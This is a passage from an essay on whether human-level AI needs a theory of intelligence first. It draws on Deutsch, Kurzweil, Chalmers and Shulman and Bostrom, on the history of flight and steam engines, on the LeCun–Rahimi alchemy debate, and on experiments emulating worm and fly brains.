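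Deutsch's claim that a theory must come first is also hard to reconcile with his own physics. He is sure that AGI is possible for much the same reason that Sandberg and Bostrom think a computer can imitate a brain. A sufficiently detailed copy of his brain would therefore guess and criticise as he does, even if its makers did not know Popper's theory of knowledge. His argument works better against writing an AGI from scratch than against copying a brain.

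In the online discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a reader answered the claim of six decades without progress by saying that graphical models had been an important advance. Whether they count depends on what AGI requires, and ordinary performance tests have little bearing on Deutsch's standard. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he responds to a test that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed for a future GPT-8. Deutsch says that nobody can test for AGI as they would test software, because human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations. If he is right, a machine could do nearly all the cognitive work a person can and still not qualify, and his argument would be about a different target from the one most forecasters have in mind.

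### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves also thought that understanding had to come first, but they expected it to be complicated. Their article *The Singularity Isn't Near* (MIT Technology Review, October 2011) responded to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted that machines would far surpass human intelligence by 2045. In a passage that *Existential risk from AI* quotes, they write that "without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition, we can't create the software".

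Allen and Greaves doubted that such understanding would arrive on Kurzweil's schedule, because breakthroughs come irregularly and sometimes force scientists to reconsider what they thought was settled. They also described a "complexity brake": the more deeply scientists understand a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it, and the more complicated their theories become. Better tools might therefore not speed up progress, because the remaining questions get harder.

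AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists three possible routes to human-level software: gaining a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen expects none of these by 2045. He argues that duplication fails because a scan is useless without knowledge of how the parts behave. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* cites Allen and Greaves's example that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate its flight.

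Within days, Lincoln Cannon objected in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011) that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. The two sides are partly talking about different things. Allen and Greaves argue that a scan does not show how the brain's components work, and understanding those components does not require a theory of cognition.

The neuroscientist Christof Koch tried to quantify the difficulty in *Modular Biological Complexity* (2012), a paper supported by Allen's family foundation. He argued that completely understanding a living system means probing a large share of the interactions among its parts, over times from microseconds to years. If any group of parts might matter, the number of possible interactions grows extremely fast as parts are added. Ten parts can be sorted into groups in 115,975 ways. According to Scientific American's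 *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain*, he estimated that the work would take on the order of ten million years for the roughly two million neurons of a visual cortex, even if it sped up in line with Moore's law.

That estimate is for the worst case, in which no part can be studied separately. If the ten parts form two sets of five that barely affect each other, a researcher has only 52 groupings to consider in each set, or 104 in all. So how strongly the brake slows research depends on how far the brain divides into modules, which can't be worked out from Koch's arithmetic.

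Kurzweil (2011) replied on 19 October 2011 in *Kurzweil responds*. He complained that Allen seemed not to have read the 2005 book whose title he was parodying, since Allen cited only a 2001 essay. He also attacked the view of the brain behind the complexity brake. In a passage Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, Allen and Greaves had written that evolution precisely shaped every structure in the brain to do a particular thing, whereas a computer has billions of identical transistors. Kurzweil answered that this was impossible, because the brain's inborn design has to fit in the genome. He estimated that the genome contains about 50 million bytes after compression, roughly half of which concern the brain.

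On those figures, each byte would have to cover some four million of the brain's 100 trillion synapses. Kurzweil is right that the genes can't specify each synapse individually, so the brain must repeat a limited set of designs and leave the rest to growth and learning. But a short description can still be very hard to understand. For example, it is hard to work out what a program does from its machine code. The size of the genome limits how much there is to understand, but we can infer little from it about how long that will take.

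AI Impacts concluded that Allen's article did not contain enough evidence to settle the matter, because nobody had comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI. Kurzweil's reply did not supply any. Someone can know that progress is slow and that there is far to go without knowing whether the goal will be reached by 2045.

### Necessary, quickest or safest

"Theory must come first" can mean that nobody will build human-level AI without a theory of intelligence, that a theory is the quickest way to build it, or that only a theory will make it safe. Its proponents do not all defend the same claim.

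Deutsch says a theory is necessary. Allen and Greaves agree, although the knowledge of the brain they require would include much detail about its parts. Yudkowsky's parable also reads as a claim of necessity, but he did not hold to it strictly. In 2008 he told Hanson that whole brain emulation might be physically possible, and he gave a small but serious chance to AI appearing within five years, probably in a form that would not be good for people.

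Yudkowsky was more consistent in thinking emulation a poor investment. Hanson replied that he expected emulation to be feasible within about half a century, so another kind of AI would come first only if it was easier than Yudkowsky kept saying. Allen and Greaves's main point was that theory develops slowly. Deutsch thought one idea might be enough but did not predict when anyone would have it.

On safety, Yudkowsky believed that a "friendly" AI, one whose goals are good for humanity, would have to rest on exact mathematics, while an emulation had at least some chance of turning out well without it. A reader of *Artificial Addition* compared AGI to William Tell's shot at the apple on his son's head, where a near miss could be disastrous. Deutsch, by contrast, thinks that trying to make an AGI incapable of breaking preset rules would remove the creativity that makes it an AGI, and that treating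 a creative being this way would be slavery and likely to end in disaster. He wants a theory so that people know what they are creating and how to live with it.

The safety claim can be true even if the other two are false. If somebody built human-level AI tomorrow without understanding it, a theory would have been neither necessary nor the quickest route, but Yudkowsky's worry about what the machine will do would become more urgent.

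### Shooting blindfolded

Yudkowsky argues that clever ideas for AI keep failing because their inventors can't see the obstacles. "Until you know your idea will work," he writes, "it won't." He compares people who try to get around their ignorance to someone shooting blindfolded at a distant target and insisting that nobody can prove he will miss.

Yudkowsky is right that failing to see an obstacle is no evidence that the way is clear, at least for someone who wouldn't recognise one. But that ignorance is no evidence that an obstacle exists, either. Taken literally, Yudkowsky's sentence would also be a reason to reject the search for a theory of intelligence, since nobody knows that the search will succeed.

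He can reply that if only a tiny fraction of possible designs are intelligent, a design chosen in ignorance will almost certainly not be one of them. This is a good argument against picking designs at random, but builders often get some feedback. A lock with ten dials, each numbered from 0 to 9, has ten billion combinations, and someone trying one a second would need about 160 years on average to open it. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right number, the same person needs at most 100 tries and can open the lock in under two minutes, still with no idea how it works. The scores used in training a neural network give roughly this kind of feedback.

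Emulation is another way to avoid searching blindly through a vast space of designs for an intelligent one, because it starts from a brain that already works. Its engineers still have to avoid introducing fatal errors, which may be extremely difficult.

A theory-first author still has a good reply to the lock argument, which is that the clicks might belong to a different lock, so a rising score might not mean progress towards intelligence. If a builder rewards a calculator for each correct sum below a hundred, its score will rise steadily as its table of answers fills up, but the finished calculator still won't be able to add two hundred and two hundred. Deutsch's objection to judging machines by their behaviour is similar. Yudkowsky can also point to the many confident schemes for AI that have failed. But he offers only cases where people needed an insight, and his record would need to include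 the cases where trial and error succeeded to carry much weight.

Argument alone can therefore show that "nobody has proved it impossible" is a poor reason to fund a project, and that "nobody understands it" is a poor reason to call one hopeless. But to find out whether intelligence resembles addition, we have to observe how machines perform. If intelligence has an indispensable core that we can build only by understanding it, machines built without that core should keep failing just outside the range of their examples, as the calculators did. If they keep improving at problems nobody prepared them for, either they don't need the core or training can find it without anyone's help.

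## What existence proofs and past inventions can show

In 2008 Yudkowsky recalled asking Ray Kurzweil why he kept talking about modelling the human brain. Kurzweil replied, in effect, that this approach saves people from having to understand intelligence. Yudkowsky objected that working without understanding is always the hardest way. Kurzweil then said that audiences don't believe anyone can understand intelligence, so he talks about brain modelling because it clearly shows that AI is possible. Yudkowsky answered that the thought experiment people find easiest to accept is no guide to what will happen.

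The only record of this exchange is Yudkowsky's, and it paraphrases both speakers. By his account, they were arguing about different things. Kurzweil was using the brain as an existence proof, a working example that shows something is possible. Yudkowsky wanted to know how people would build AI, and a working brain is much weaker evidence about that.

### From "possible" to "before long"

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned the existence proof into two arguments with numbered premises. His emulation argument runs:

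1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine, before long.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers defines a machine as a system of parts that behave and interact according to laws. He uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops people from using a capacity they have, such as a nuclear war or a decision to prevent the research. His "emulation" only has to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour, a looser standard than Sandberg and Bostrom's.

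Every premise has had opponents. Some dualists would reject premise 1 because they think nonphysical processes affect what the brain does. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computational machine could emulate human thought. Chalmers replies that an AI need not be an ordinary computer, so if thought depends on some exotic physical process, engineers could build that process into the machine. John Searle and Ned Block doubted that an emulation would have a mind. Chalmers sets their doubts aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour.

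Premise 2 is the one that involves a date, and Chalmers supports it in two ways. He argues that engineers could emulate any machine by simulating its smallest physical processes closely enough. This argument is about what is possible, and it may require a computer that nobody can build. He also points out that biologists keep learning more about living machines and that simulations keep improving, with no limit in sight. This progress is evidence about the date, but it supports "within centuries" far better than "within decades". Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

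His evolutionary argument is shorter:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI, before long.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Evolution produced intelligence without having any intelligence or foresight, so engineers, who have both, should be able to do it much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec similarly argued in 1976 that the existence of several intelligent animals should make us confident of matching them "in short order", just as birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible before people managed it.

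Moravec's comparison is a poor guide to timing. Birds were as good an existence proof of flight in 1500, when Leonardo da Vinci was sketching flapping machines, as in 1900, three years before the Wright brothers' first powered flight. Similarly, physicists have known since the late 1930s that fusion powers the Sun, but no fusion plant supplies an electricity grid yet. A reactor also cannot work the way the Sun does, because the Sun relies on its enormous mass to hold its fuel together.

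Fusion also shows why expecting AI before long doesn't mean expecting it by emulation. Chalmers says his arguments don't establish how people will first achieve AI. He lists emulation, artificial evolution, machine learning and direct programming as possibilities, and doubts only direct programming. Someone could therefore accept every premise of the emulation argument and still expect a trained network to arrive first.

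### Why evolution's success may say little

The evolutionary argument has a further weakness, which Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom analysed in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (2012). They compare two possibilities. In one, small improvements lead smoothly from simple nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life eventually produce intelligent beings. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life does. In both cases, all the beings who ask how hard intelligence was to evolve live on planets where it evolved, so the fact that it evolved on Earth does not by itself show which possibility is true.

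How much we can learn from our own existence depends on a disputed question in probability theory, which Shulman and Bostrom explain with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You wake up, find that your room is one of the first ten, and have to judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

According to the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random pick from all the people who exist. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, and had a 1 in 100 chance if it landed tails. So

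P(heads) = 1 / (1 + 1/100) = 100/101, or about 99 per cent.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is evidence for a world with many people. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, so before seeing your room number you should think tails a hundred times as likely as heads. Learning your room number then cancels this out exactly, leaving the odds even.

Under SSA, as in the lottery example, our existence is not evidence about whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve. SIA favours easy evolution by a factor of up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because easy evolution would produce that many more observers like us. No biologist could find enough evidence to outweigh such a factor. Shulman and Bostrom mention that some people object to reaching so strong a conclusion with so little reference to the facts. That seems a good reason not to base a forecast on SIA.

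Under SSA, we need evidence that the selection effect doesn't bias. We were bound to find intelligence among our own ancestors, so we have to look at other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, yet octopuses evolved memory and tool use. Crows and elephants also became clever after their lines split from ours, about 300 million and 100 million years ago respectively. So once nervous systems existed, getting from a worm's abilities to a crow's probably didn't require extraordinary luck.

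This evidence does not extend to human-level intelligence, which evolved only once, perhaps because the first species to reach it prevents others from doing so. A crow's brain may use methods that cannot scale up to human thought, just as a chess program's methods are useless for most other tasks.

The time evolution took to produce humans is also evidence about how many unlikely steps it needed. Suppose there were n such steps, which had to happen in order, and each had a small, constant chance of happening in any given year. The chance of completing them all within a time t then grows in proportion to tⁿ. If the Earth can support life for 5.5 billion years and we appeared after 4.4 billion, we took 80 per cent of the time available. Among planets where all the steps are completed, the share that finish this early is 0.8ⁿ, which is 51 per cent for three steps, 21 per cent for seven and about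 1 per cent for twenty. Our early arrival is therefore evidence against a long series of unlikely steps. It doesn't show how unlikely any single step was, because even a step that normally takes a trillion years must have happened quickly on any planet where observers evolved.

The same model makes it very unlikely that more than one such step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. This is consistent with Deutsch's suggestion that a single idea separates us from apes, and also with the view that nothing especially difficult happened in that time.

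Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect does not severely weaken the evolutionary argument. But even if intelligence was easy to evolve, it doesn't follow that engineers will find it easy to design. Shulman and Bostrom stress that this conclusion needs a separate premise about how good engineers are at finding new methods, supported by evidence other than the history of life.

### What a working brain does establish

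An existence proof is strong evidence against claims that something is impossible. Human brains show that some arrangements of matter can learn a language and prove theorems. Landgrebe and Smith deny only that a computer can do these things, so to use the brain as evidence against them, one must also assume that a computer can calculate whatever matters in the brain's behaviour.

The brain also sets an upper limit on the hardware that intelligence requires. An adult's brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts, so some arrangement of that much matter, with that much power, is enough. Turning this into a limit on computers is harder, because the computing power needed to imitate a brain depends enormously on how much of its chemistry the model has to include, as Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of detail showed. Some forecasters still choose a level and use the brain as a yardstick.

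Evolution gives a much looser limit, this time on the search for a design. Shulman and Bostrom put the number of neurons in the world's insects at about 10²⁴, a deliberately high figure, and raise it to 10²⁵ to take in all other animals. Simulating a very simple model of one neuron takes about 1,000 arithmetic operations for every second of its life. To rerun a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would have to perform

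10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × 10³ = 10³⁷ operations per second.

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that rerunning evolution would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. The fastest computer of the time managed 10¹⁶, and they thought that even another century of Moore's law would not close the gap. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, but the saving might be 5, 10 or 25 factors of ten, and Shulman and Bostrom could not tell which. If Earth was one of the few planets where intelligence evolved, even 10⁴⁴ would be too low, because a fair rerun would have to include the planets where it didn't.

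### From feathers to a wind tunnel

Existence proofs don't show how much an inventor has to understand, so both sides also appeal to the history of technology, most often to flight. Yudkowsky pointed out that many early flying machines had feathers and a beak and didn't fly, and he thought plans to copy the brain were the same mistake. In his view, people who find flight mysterious imagine copying a bird exactly because they then don't have to imagine solving the mystery.

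Progress came when people began to separate lift from propulsion, which a bird's wings provide together. Around 1800 the English engineer George Cayley proposed a fixed wing to hold the machine up and a separate mechanism to push it forward. In Germany, Otto Lilienthal studied storks and measured the force of the air on curved surfaces mounted on a rotating arm. He published the results in 1889 in *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation*, then made about 2,000 glides before a crash killed him in 1896.

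Wilbur and Orville Wright began with Lilienthal's figures. Designers of the time calculated lift as

L = k × S × V² × C

where S is the area of the wing, V is the airspeed, C is a coefficient from a table such as Lilienthal's, and k is a constant for the pressure of moving air. The usual value of k, in pounds, square feet and miles per hour, was 0.005. For a wing of 300 square feet at 20 miles per hour, with a coefficient of 0.5, the formula predicts a lift of 300 pounds. But the Wrights' 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated.

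Back in Ohio that autumn, they built a wooden wind tunnel and tested up to 200 small model wings, using balances made from hacksaw blades and bicycle spokes. They concluded that k should be about 0.0033, which reduces the 300 pounds to 198. Much of the remaining shortfall came from the shape of their wing, since Lilienthal's table was for a different shape. They also found that long, narrow wings worked better than short, wide ones. They used these results in their 1902 glider, which flew well, and in December 1903 they flew with an engine.

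The Wrights had a good deal of algorithmic understanding. They knew what the wings, propellers and controls each had to do and how they worked together, and they had measured their components carefully. But they lacked a general theory of why a curved wing produces lift. Mathematicians were only beginning to work one out in the same decade, and Ludwig Prandtl's theory of real, finite wings came during the First World War.

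Flight therefore gives little support to the claim that a general theory must come first, but it isn't an example of building blindly either. It is also weaker evidence about emulation than Yudkowsky suggested, because a machine with feathers and a beak copies how a bird looks, whereas an emulation is supposed to copy how each part behaves. Hanson replied that if designing aeroplanes had been hard enough, people might well have flown first by emulating birds. Designing aeroplanes turned out to be easier. The German company Festo didn't fly a convincing robot copy of a gull until 2011, when its engineers had a century of aerodynamics to draw on.

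The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* uses flight to answer people who think the brain is too complex or mysterious for machines to match. It describes similar worries someone might have had about birds. A diagram of bones, muscles and wing surfaces might be too coarse, because it leaves out the air that seeps between the feathers and the tiny eddies that a bird reacts to by instinct. The person might also object that no machine can grow new feathers. Aeroplanes turned out not to need any of this. The example is a good reply to someone who assumes that every detail of the brain is essential to intelligence, but it doesn't help people trying to emulate a brain, who still have to find out which details they need to copy.

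### Steam before thermodynamics

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of an English mine by 1712. Steam filled a cylinder below a piston, then a jet of cold water condensed it. This left a partial vacuum, and the weight of the atmosphere pushed the piston down. Nobody had a correct theory of heat, but experimenters had known since the 1640s that air has weight and had shown what a vacuum could do. Newcomen was an ironmonger, and it is uncertain how much of this he had heard about, but he clearly knew what his engine did at each stage.

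In the 1760s James Watt, an instrument maker at the University of Glasgow, was repairing a model of Newcomen's engine and noticed how much steam it used. He measured the loss and found that much of the steam went into reheating the cylinder, which cold water had just cooled. He solved this by condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder could stay hot. He needed careful measurement and a clear idea of where the heat was going, but no general theory.

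That began with the French engineer Sadi Carnot in 1824, more than a century after Newcomen. Carnot showed that there is a limit to the work any engine can get from heat, whatever it is made of. In modern terms, the greatest possible efficiency is

1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100°C and a condenser at 30°C, this is 1 − 303/373, or 19 per cent. Newcomen's engines had turned less than 1 per cent of the heat in their coal into work. Without the formula, an engineer could see that one engine was better than another but not how much room was left for improvement. Rudolf Diesel later set out from Carnot's theory when he designed his own engine in the 1890s.

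Like the Wrights, Newcomen and Watt understood the procedure but lacked the general theory. So inventors can get a long way without the kind of theory that Deutsch and Yudkowsky wanted for AI. But neither case resembles a trained network. Watt could explain why his engine needed a condenser, while a network's makers often don't know what procedure it follows.

### Has anyone copied a system without understanding it?

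In the same 2008 discussion, Yudkowsky challenged supporters of brain modelling to name one case in which people had reverse-engineered a system by copying its lowest level without understanding how its higher levels were organised. He then asked for a second case and asked whether either was important.

One candidate is the Tu-4, a Soviet copy of the American B-29 bomber. In 1944 three B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East, and Stalin ordered an exact copy. Andrei Tupolev's design bureau took one apart and reproduced it piece by piece, and the Tu-4 flew in 1947. It was important because it gave the Soviet Union a bomber that could carry nuclear weapons. But it fails the test, because Tupolev's engineers had designed bombers themselves and needed that knowledge to make the copy. American factories rolled aluminium sheet to thicknesses in inches, while Soviet ones used millimetres,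 so for each part the engineers had to decide whether a slightly thicker or thinner sheet would do.

A microchip comes closer. Around 2010 a group of enthusiasts photographed the inside of the 6502, a 1975 processor used in many early home computers, and traced its roughly 3,500 transistors and their connections. They then simulated each transistor as a switch, and the simulated chip ran the original's programs. This is the scan, translate and simulate plan for a brain on a very small scale, and the simulation contained no description of how the processor decodes an instruction. But the chip's designers had documented it thoroughly, which made the copy easy to check but also not especially important. The enthusiasts also had to characterise little more than one type of part, whereas Byrnes's examples suggest that a brain has a great many.

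Genetics offers the best cases. In 2005 American researchers used gene sequences from victims' preserved tissue to rebuild the influenza virus that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. Nobody knew why this strain had been so deadly, and the team rebuilt it partly to find out. Their work meets the challenge Yudkowsky issued in 2008.

In 2010 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute assembled a bacterial genome about a million letters long and put it into a cell of a related species. The cell began to grow and divide under the new genome's control. When the same institute produced a stripped-down version in 2016, about a third of its 473 genes had unknown functions.

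These copies succeeded for reasons that don't apply to a brain. A genome is a string of four kinds of letter, so a machine can read it exactly, and a missing letter is a definite error. More importantly, a living cell already contains the machinery that reads the string and acts on it, so the researchers didn't have to understand that machinery or build it. An emulation team would have to write the equivalent themselves, as rules for every kind of neuron and synapse.

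The bacterium also shows how people can repair something they do not fully understand. A single missing letter in an essential gene held up the project for months. The team found the faulty region by replacing sections of the synthetic genome with natural ones until the cell survived. Byrnes argued that builders whose brain simulation misbehaved would have no clue how to fix it. They would have a clue if they could swap parts between the faulty copy and a working original. The closest available method is to connect a model of one region to a living brain, as Berger has tried with the hippocampus.

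Yudkowsky also expected anyone who made real progress in modelling the brain to learn enough to build something simpler instead, and these cases don't refute that. It didn't happen with the influenza virus, which researchers copied before they could explain it, but rebuilding the virus took a few researchers a few years. A brain would take far longer, which would give people many more chances to find a short cut.

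### Alchemy at a machine learning conference

The same argument about theory and invention broke out among AI researchers in December 2017. Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht had won the Test of Time award at NIPS, the field's main conference. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reported that Rahimi said in his acceptance speech that "machine learning has become alchemy". He complained that researchers were relying on a growing collection of tricks that worked well but that nobody could explain.

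In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. In his examples, the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics, radio before information theory, and the computer before computer science. He said this happens because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it has become useful. He likened attacking the field for lacking a theory to criticising Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Carnot, who later studied the theory behind it.

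LeCun also gave an example from AI. Nobody could prove that training a neural network would lead to a good solution, although in practice it often did. According to LeCun, researchers abandoned neural networks for more than ten years in favour of methods that came with proofs. He compared them to someone who lost his car keys elsewhere but searches under a street lamp because the light is better. LeCun was not neutral, since he had spent his career on neural networks. Even so, this example is better evidence than his list of inventions, because it comes from AI and shows that waiting for theory can delay progress.

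Rahimi wanted something more modest than LeCun supposed, and he was not asking anyone to slow down. In his *Response to Yann LeCun*, he agreed that alchemical methods are important because they speed research up. He asked for "simple experiments, simple theorems" that would let newcomers learn what the best practitioners know by intuition. *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), which he and Recht published within days of the talk, explains that by "rigor" they meant better experiments more than additional mathematics.

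The addendum also gives examples of what such experiments can reveal. Practitioners adjust a network's design until the standard training procedure works on it, so a procedure that fits the training examples faster can do worse on new ones. Another example from the talk was a training failure that followed a change in how a program rounded numbers. A colleague traced it to a bug, though it had looked like evidence that the training method was fragile. The method, Adam, divides by 1 − βᵗ at step t, where β is a setting that is normally 0.999. The new rounding had turned 0.999 into 1, so the program was dividing by zero.

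LeCun was right that the aeroplane came before a full theory of lift, but it came after the Wrights had tested model wings one at a time in a wind tunnel and corrected a constant that everyone else was using. His example therefore supports Rahimi, who was asking for this kind of testing. Since 2017, large language models have become the most prominent case of engineering that ran ahead of theory, and researchers have kept arguing about it. Zico Kolter's 2024 keynote, *Is this really science*, was subtitled "A lukewarm defense of alchemy".

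### How the choice of cases decides the answer

Whether the inventions on LeCun's list came before theory depends on which theory is meant, and a writer who wants theory to come second can nearly always name a later, more complete one. Radio came before information theory, which Claude Shannon published in 1948. But James Clerk Maxwell predicted radio waves in the 1860s, and Heinrich Hertz produced them in the 1880s to test the prediction, before anyone used them to send messages. Similarly, Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic computer.

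Other fields supply examples that favour theory. The first nuclear reactor, built in 1942, followed a calculated plan for a chain reaction. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (Windows on Theory, 2018) compares cryptography before Shannon, and before the invention of public keys in the 1970s, to alchemy. Cryptography differs from flight because an inventor can see a bad wing fail, while a bad cipher seems to work until an enemy breaks it. Trial and error is much safer where failures are obvious. Someone worried about AI that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards would say that AI is more like a cipher.

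Every invention on LeCun's list also succeeded. A fair list would also include attempts that failed for lack of a theory, which are harder to remember. Inventors tinkered with perpetual-motion machines for centuries, and thermodynamics eventually explained why none of them could work. The examples on the other side are selective too. A commenter in Yudkowsky's discussion observed that a car is not a synthetic horse and that solar panels are not artificial trees. But people have also made great use of living things they did not understand. Farmers grew identical fruit trees from cuttings for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. Yudkowsky excludes such cases by asking only for examples of reverse engineering.

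One remedy would be to choose the sample by a rule, such as every major invention of a given century, and to decide what counts as the relevant theory before checking the dates. Neither Yudkowsky nor LeCun did this. If ten of twenty inventions had come before their theories and ten after, each man could still have listed ten examples that supported his view.

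## Experiments on worm, fish, fly and mouse brains

Experiments on small brains test the case for emulation more directly than the history of invention can, and researchers now have enough data on a few species to build models from real wiring. How much they learn from a model depends on how much of it came from the animal. For example, a researcher who adjusts thousands of settings to make a virtual worm crawl learns less about wiring than one who adjusts a single setting.

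### What researchers can record and map

Researchers usually map wiring in dead tissue and record activity in live animals. The most common way to record many neurons at once is calcium imaging. The neurons carry a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the neuron fires, and a microscope films the glow. But the glow fades slowly, and the microscope needs time to scan the brain. If a neuron fires 50 times a second and the microscope takes one frame a second, all 50 spikes merge into one bright frame.

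Zanichelli and colleagues found that no method has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any organism's neurons at once with enough resolution to distinguish individual cells and spikes. The table combines their figures with those in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025), a companion guide by the project's leader.

| Animal | Neurons | Most recorded at once | Wiring map |
|---|---|---|---|
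| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About half, at about 2 frames a second | Complete, from about ten animals |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | About 80 per cent, at about 1 frame a second | Whole brain imaged, corrections unfinished |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 | About 1 per cent as separate cells | Complete for a female brain and a male nervous system |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 to 2 per cent, at 2 frames a second | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2 per cent of the brain |
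| Human | About 86 billion | Hundreds of neurons | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain |

The fly's row looks odd because its brain is so small yet is one of the hardest to film. Air-filled breathing tubes run through the tissue and scatter light, and many of its cell bodies are only a few thousandths of a millimetre across. The fly has the best large wiring map, but in any species it is rare to have both a wiring map and a recording of brain activity from the same individual.

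### Why 302 neurons are still too many

John White and his colleagues published the worm's wiring in 1986, after about 15 years of tracing nerve fibres by hand. Schons repeats a common complaint that there is "still no convincing digital worm."

White's map was a composite of five animals, including a larva and a male. Later maps showed that as many as 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. More seriously, the map lacks most of the component values a model needs. Researchers measure how a neuron responds to its inputs by patch clamping, which involves pressing a fine glass tube against the cell and recording its voltage. In the worm, they have to cut open its tough outer layer and hold it still, and can record only one or a few cells at a time.

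A map of the wiring also omits some of the signals. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head and filmed which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Zanichelli and colleagues report that signals often didn't flow as expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules whose effects last from seconds to hours, and biologists have identified 461 pairings between them and their receptors. No simulation of the worm includes these neuropeptides, which are the sort of chemistry Byrnes expected emulators to miss.

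OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built the first detailed model of the worm's nervous system and body together. Its members had patch-clamp data for only a few of the worm's ion channels, the pores that let current through a cell's membrane, so they borrowed values from other species. In their model, neurons send signals to muscles and the worm can crawl, but the neurons get no feedback from the body.

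BAAIWorm, which Chinese researchers released in 2024, connects a simulated worm brain to a simulated body in a closed loop. It has 136 neurons, each divided into compartments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long, with 14 types of ion channel. The body has 96 muscles and moves through simulated fluid. The worm senses a chemical and zigzags towards it. When the researchers deleted its synapses or the direct electrical junctions between cells, it moved forward poorly.

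Much of this came from fitting the model to data. The team checked five neurons against patch-clamp recordings and gave the others settings according to their function. It then adjusted the synapses until the activity of pairs of simulated neurons rose and fell together roughly as it does in real ones. The mean squared error on those correlations was 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. Since the researchers tuned the model to match such data, the match is weak evidence that they found the worm's real synaptic strengths. The zigzag is better evidence, but it is a single behaviour from 45 per cent of the neurons. The philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025) similarly write in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that worm simulation has only recently begun to succeed, imperfectly and for a narrow range of behaviour.

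Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks, without using the wiring, on recordings from 284 worms to predict each animal's next moments of brain activity. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds. The researchers estimated that predicting about two minutes would require recordings from some 8,400 worms, based on how quickly errors shrank as they added data.

Work on the worm has shown that a wiring diagram alone isn't enough to emulate a brain. It is much weaker evidence against Sandberg and Bostrom's proposal, which also requires rules for how the components behave, because nobody has measured most of the worm's components. In 2023, Gal Haspel and others proposed measuring them by stimulating every neuron in turn and recording the effects, which they expect to take thousands of hours of experiments. This would apply Koene's system identification to a whole animal.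 If they finished and the resulting model still didn't behave like a worm, that would seriously weaken the case for emulation.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The strongest evidence that wiring can predict behaviour comes from the fruit fly. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) modelled more than 127,400 of its neurons and over 50 million synapses. This is about 91 per cent of the brain, just above the threshold Zanichelli and colleagues set for the term "whole brain". Shiu co-wrote their report, so their account of his work isn't independent.

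Each model neuron is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit. Incoming spikes push its voltage up or down, the voltage leaks back towards its resting level, and if it reaches a threshold the unit fires and resets. When neuron j fires, the push it gives neuron i is

push = W × (number of synapses from j to i) × (+1 or −1).

The synapse counts come from the connectome. The sign of each connection depends on the chemical the sending neuron uses, which a separate program had predicted from the microscope images. The only free parameter was W, the strength of a single synapse, which is the same throughout the brain.

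Suppose each synapse changes a neuron's voltage by W, and the neuron fires when its voltage rises by 5W. Two excitatory neurons connect to it through 10 and 6 synapses, and an inhibitory neuron connects through 9. If all three fire together, the voltage rises by (10 + 6 − 9) × W = 7W, and the neuron fires. If a researcher silences the neuron with 6 synapses, the voltage rises by only 1W, and the neuron doesn't fire. The model makes such predictions across the whole brain, and fly geneticists can check them by silencing the same neurons in a live fly.

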